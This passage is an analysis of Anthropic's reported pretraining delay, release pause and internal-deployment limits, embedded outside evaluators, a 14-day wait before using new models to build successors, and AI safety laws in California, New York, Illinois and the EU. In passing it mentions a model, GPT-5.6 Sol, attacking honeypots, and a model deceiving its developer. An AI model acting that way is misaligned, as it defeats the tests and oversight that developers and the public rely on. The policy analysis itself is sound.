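|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model, the first stage of training | To protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment | January at the earliest, and later if Anthropic is not satisfied |
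| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers were not good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | Anthropic gave no date |

Some news reports treated two separate measures as one. The six weeks apply only to pretraining, and the release pause has no fixed length. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presented the six weeks as a delay to a public release, although it also quoted the passage that separates the measures. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) did much the same.

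The measures also address different risks. Pausing release protects the public from misuse of models that already exist, while limiting internal deployment protects Anthropic's systems and whatever they connect to. Delaying pretraining gives the company time to put security in place before there are any weights to steal.

Amodei says no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the delay in pretraining. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, Anthropic used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Nolan reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. It also began training sensitive models on isolated computers, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

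Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of Amodei's estimate of the American lead over China. The real loss is probably less than that. UA.News notes that smaller research projects continued, and Amodei expects them to make up for part of the delay.

Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. But index funds had to buy the stock that day because MSCI was adding Anthropic to its indexes, so the rise is only weak evidence that the delay didn't worry investors.

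### Whether anyone can verify the delay

The main criticism is that outsiders have only Anthropic's word for the pause. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic also decides when its security and alignment are good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that the company might have finished pretraining one set of models and be using its computers for the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway.

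Another commenter replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. This is fairly persuasive about the training itself, because a large run is hard to hide from the people working on it. It is less persuasive about the original date, which fewer people may have known and companies often change for ordinary reasons.

Tech Trenches reports that Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in pretraining a new model, to protect its weights from theft. A false statement in a prospectus can lead to lawsuits, so the author believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The early disclosure also makes it less likely that Amodei invented the delay for his essay. A false claim about the delay could also violate California's SB 53, which bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk.

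These legal risks make an outright lie unlikely, but they do not establish how long the delay was or what it achieved. An outside evaluator could settle most of this by checking whether Anthropic's plans from before the decision contained a November date, when the run started, what standard the company set for ending the delay, and whether it had met that standard. The answers would reveal almost nothing useful to a rival.

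### Evaluators with employee-like access

Anthropic already has people who could answer those questions. In September, Amodei committed the company to using embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access similar to an employee's. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. Other outside testers usually get only a nearly finished model, for a few weeks. An embedded evaluator can also read plans, talk to staff and see whether the company follows its own rules during training.

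METR's first results suggest that working inside a company lets outside researchers make estimates they couldn't make from benchmark scores alone. Its researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Tech Trenches. They estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that about 80% of the speed-up probably came from Anthropic's own use of AI.

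Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company may have had good commercial or security reasons, but readers have to trust METR's reasoning where they might otherwise have checked it. METR also said that its evidence from staff was very hard to interpret.

Employee-like access does not let evaluators stop a launch. If they find a serious problem, they can warn executives or, if the contract allows it, the public. Anthropic also chooses its evaluators and can end the arrangement. A useful contract would let evaluators publish a short statement on whether a launch was held and whether Anthropic met its own conditions for lifting the hold, even if the company removed the details.

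### Waiting before a model helps build its successor

Amodei also wants a delay between finishing one model and using it to develop the next. He is concerned about recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better AI models. He says today's models cannot do this without people but may be able to soon.

Anthropic will now wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei calls the wait an experiment and says the company may lengthen it. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. He compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

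The comparison holds up well in a simple model. If it takes T days to build a new model and developers must then wait W days before using it, they can complete at most 365/(T + W) generations a year:

| Time to build a model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 4.1 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73 | 19 | 5.6 | 3.8 |

A 14-day wait barely slows a developer that takes four months to build a model. If AI cut that to five days, the same wait would reduce the number of generations of models from 73 to 19 a year, and a 90-day wait would reduce it to about four. A fixed wait therefore has little effect while progress is slow and the most effect if progress suddenly speeds up. The table overstates the effect in one respect, because staff and older models can keep working on the next model during the wait.

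The wait also has gaps. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between safety work and capabilities work, and that the essay does not promise a published log of which projects used the new model. The line can be unclear because a better method for finding errors in a model's reasoning, for example, could make the model both safer and more capable. A company could also release many small improvements and claim that none advances the frontier. An embedded evaluator with access to the log could catch much of this.

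Time alone does not make a model safer. OpenAI learned that GPT-5.6 Sol would attack honeypots only after it thought to test for that. A 14-day wait is valuable if evaluators have a list of such tests ready when training ends. If they spend the first ten days agreeing on what to test, they may need longer.

### What the laws require before release

Three American states have turned parts of these voluntary policies into law. The European Union has a code of practice that developers can sign to show they comply with the AI Act. Most large American developers have signed it, though Meta refused and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

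| Rules | What a large developer must report by release | Can a regulator block the release? | Classified or secret facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A public summary of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators | No, the state can seek fines | The developer may leave them out but must give a reason where possible and keep the full text for five years |
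| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | The same | Not because a model is dangerous | The same |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | A similar public report | The law relies on fines | Probably similar, because the law follows California's template |
| EU code of practice, published in July 2025 | A detailed safety report to the EU's AI Office | The developer must hold back a model whose risks are unacceptable, and the Commission can restrict one under the AI Act | The AI Office gets everything unless national security law forbids it, and public summaries can leave out sensitive details |

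The California law (AGORA's *California SB 53*, 2025) lets a developer publish its report when it releases the model, and a system card counts if it contains the required information. The law could therefore have prevented some of the late cards of 2025, but it doesn't give outsiders any time to read the card before people start using the model. Under the EU code, a developer acting in good faith can send a short interim report and complete it up to 15 working days later.

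The laws do make a company's own promises more binding. California and New York both require large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. California's maximum is $1 million, according to BillTrack50 (2025). At Anthropic's annualized revenue in May, a company takes in $1 million about every 11 minutes. The fine is too small to outweigh the profit from a successful launch, so any deterrence comes mostly from the embarrassment of breaking the law.

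Enforcing a company's own promises may also encourage it to promise less. A developer that commits to holding back a model at a precise threshold can break the law by launching it, but a developer with a vague policy probably can't. In both states, a developer that changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons. It could apparently weaken a rule, launch a model and explain the change weeks later. Requiring publication before the change takes effect would close this gap with almost no extra work.

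New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in 2025 that would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final amendment, which the governor signed on 27 March 2026 according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), removed that ban. A large developer still needs a current disclosure statement to operate a frontier model in the state, but the statement covers the developer's owners, addresses and contacts. The penalty for operating without one is $1,000 a day.

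Illinois is the only one of the three states to require outside audits. Large developers must pay an independent auditor to examine their compliance every year, starting in January 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the law also strengthens internal reporting for whistleblowers. An annual audit may come months after a launch, so it can discourage a company from breaking its rules but will rarely catch a violation before the launch.

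The state laws also cover internal deployment. Every three months, large developers in California and New York must normally send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, which is a sensible compromise because officials can still notice if a company has used a model internally for months without assessing it.

Both laws leave a larger gap for military use, because they exclude lawful federal government activity from their definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's public report can therefore omit the dangers of using a model in a lawful military operation, even if nothing about those dangers is classified. For other subjects, the developer decides what to omit on national security grounds. It must keep the full text, so investigators may be able to check later whether the reason was genuine.

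The laws might also not cover many incidents like those of 2026. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident and California gives them 15 days, but both define such incidents narrowly. Most of the categories in their definitions require death, injury or a catastrophe that seriously harms more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk. The EU code is broader here and gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

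*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, defends the law as a way to gather evidence when officials know too little to write detailed rules. Companies design their own precautions and disclose them, and the government checks their claims. The report accepts that California needs better evaluators and more information about serious incidents. This is a good case for starting with disclosure, but no one should take a law meant to gather evidence as assurance that a dangerous launch would be stopped.

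### A legal power to block

Amodei now wants federal law to go further, with mandatory tests by government agencies or organisations they license, and a power to block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. UA.News reports that companies would also have to assess risks before each training run and before internal use. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei concedes that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

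A bill that Anthropic drafted earlier in the autumn was much weaker. Tech Trenches reports that under the leaked draft, only the Commerce Department could ask a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, but two days after it became news, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise that provision. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Amodei's essay instead says states should be free to go further in most areas.

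Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about the states and about keeping companies liable for harm even when they have complied with the law. But he doubts that Anthropic's standards are high enough, and argues that a company racing at the frontier to set an example also pushes its rivals to go faster. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, has nearly the opposite worry. Freedom Bunker reports that he thinks Amodei would give officials a kill switch without explaining who would control those officials, and that costly rules would protect the companies already at the top.

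The proposal would apply only to developers at or near the frontier, so most start-ups would not have to pay for it. A start-up trying to reach the frontier would have to pay, with far less money than Anthropic has. Le Pogam's concern about officials is harder to answer after the Fable 5 suspension, although a law could entitle a blocked company to written reasons, a decision by a set deadline and an appeal.

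Johnson reports that Amodei suggested CAISSI as the agency that could decide when a pause is needed. CAISSI does not yet have the budget or staff to do this well. A regulator that cannot finish its tests on time will either delay safe models or approve dangerous ones by default, so Congress would need to fund the testing before requiring every launch to wait for it.
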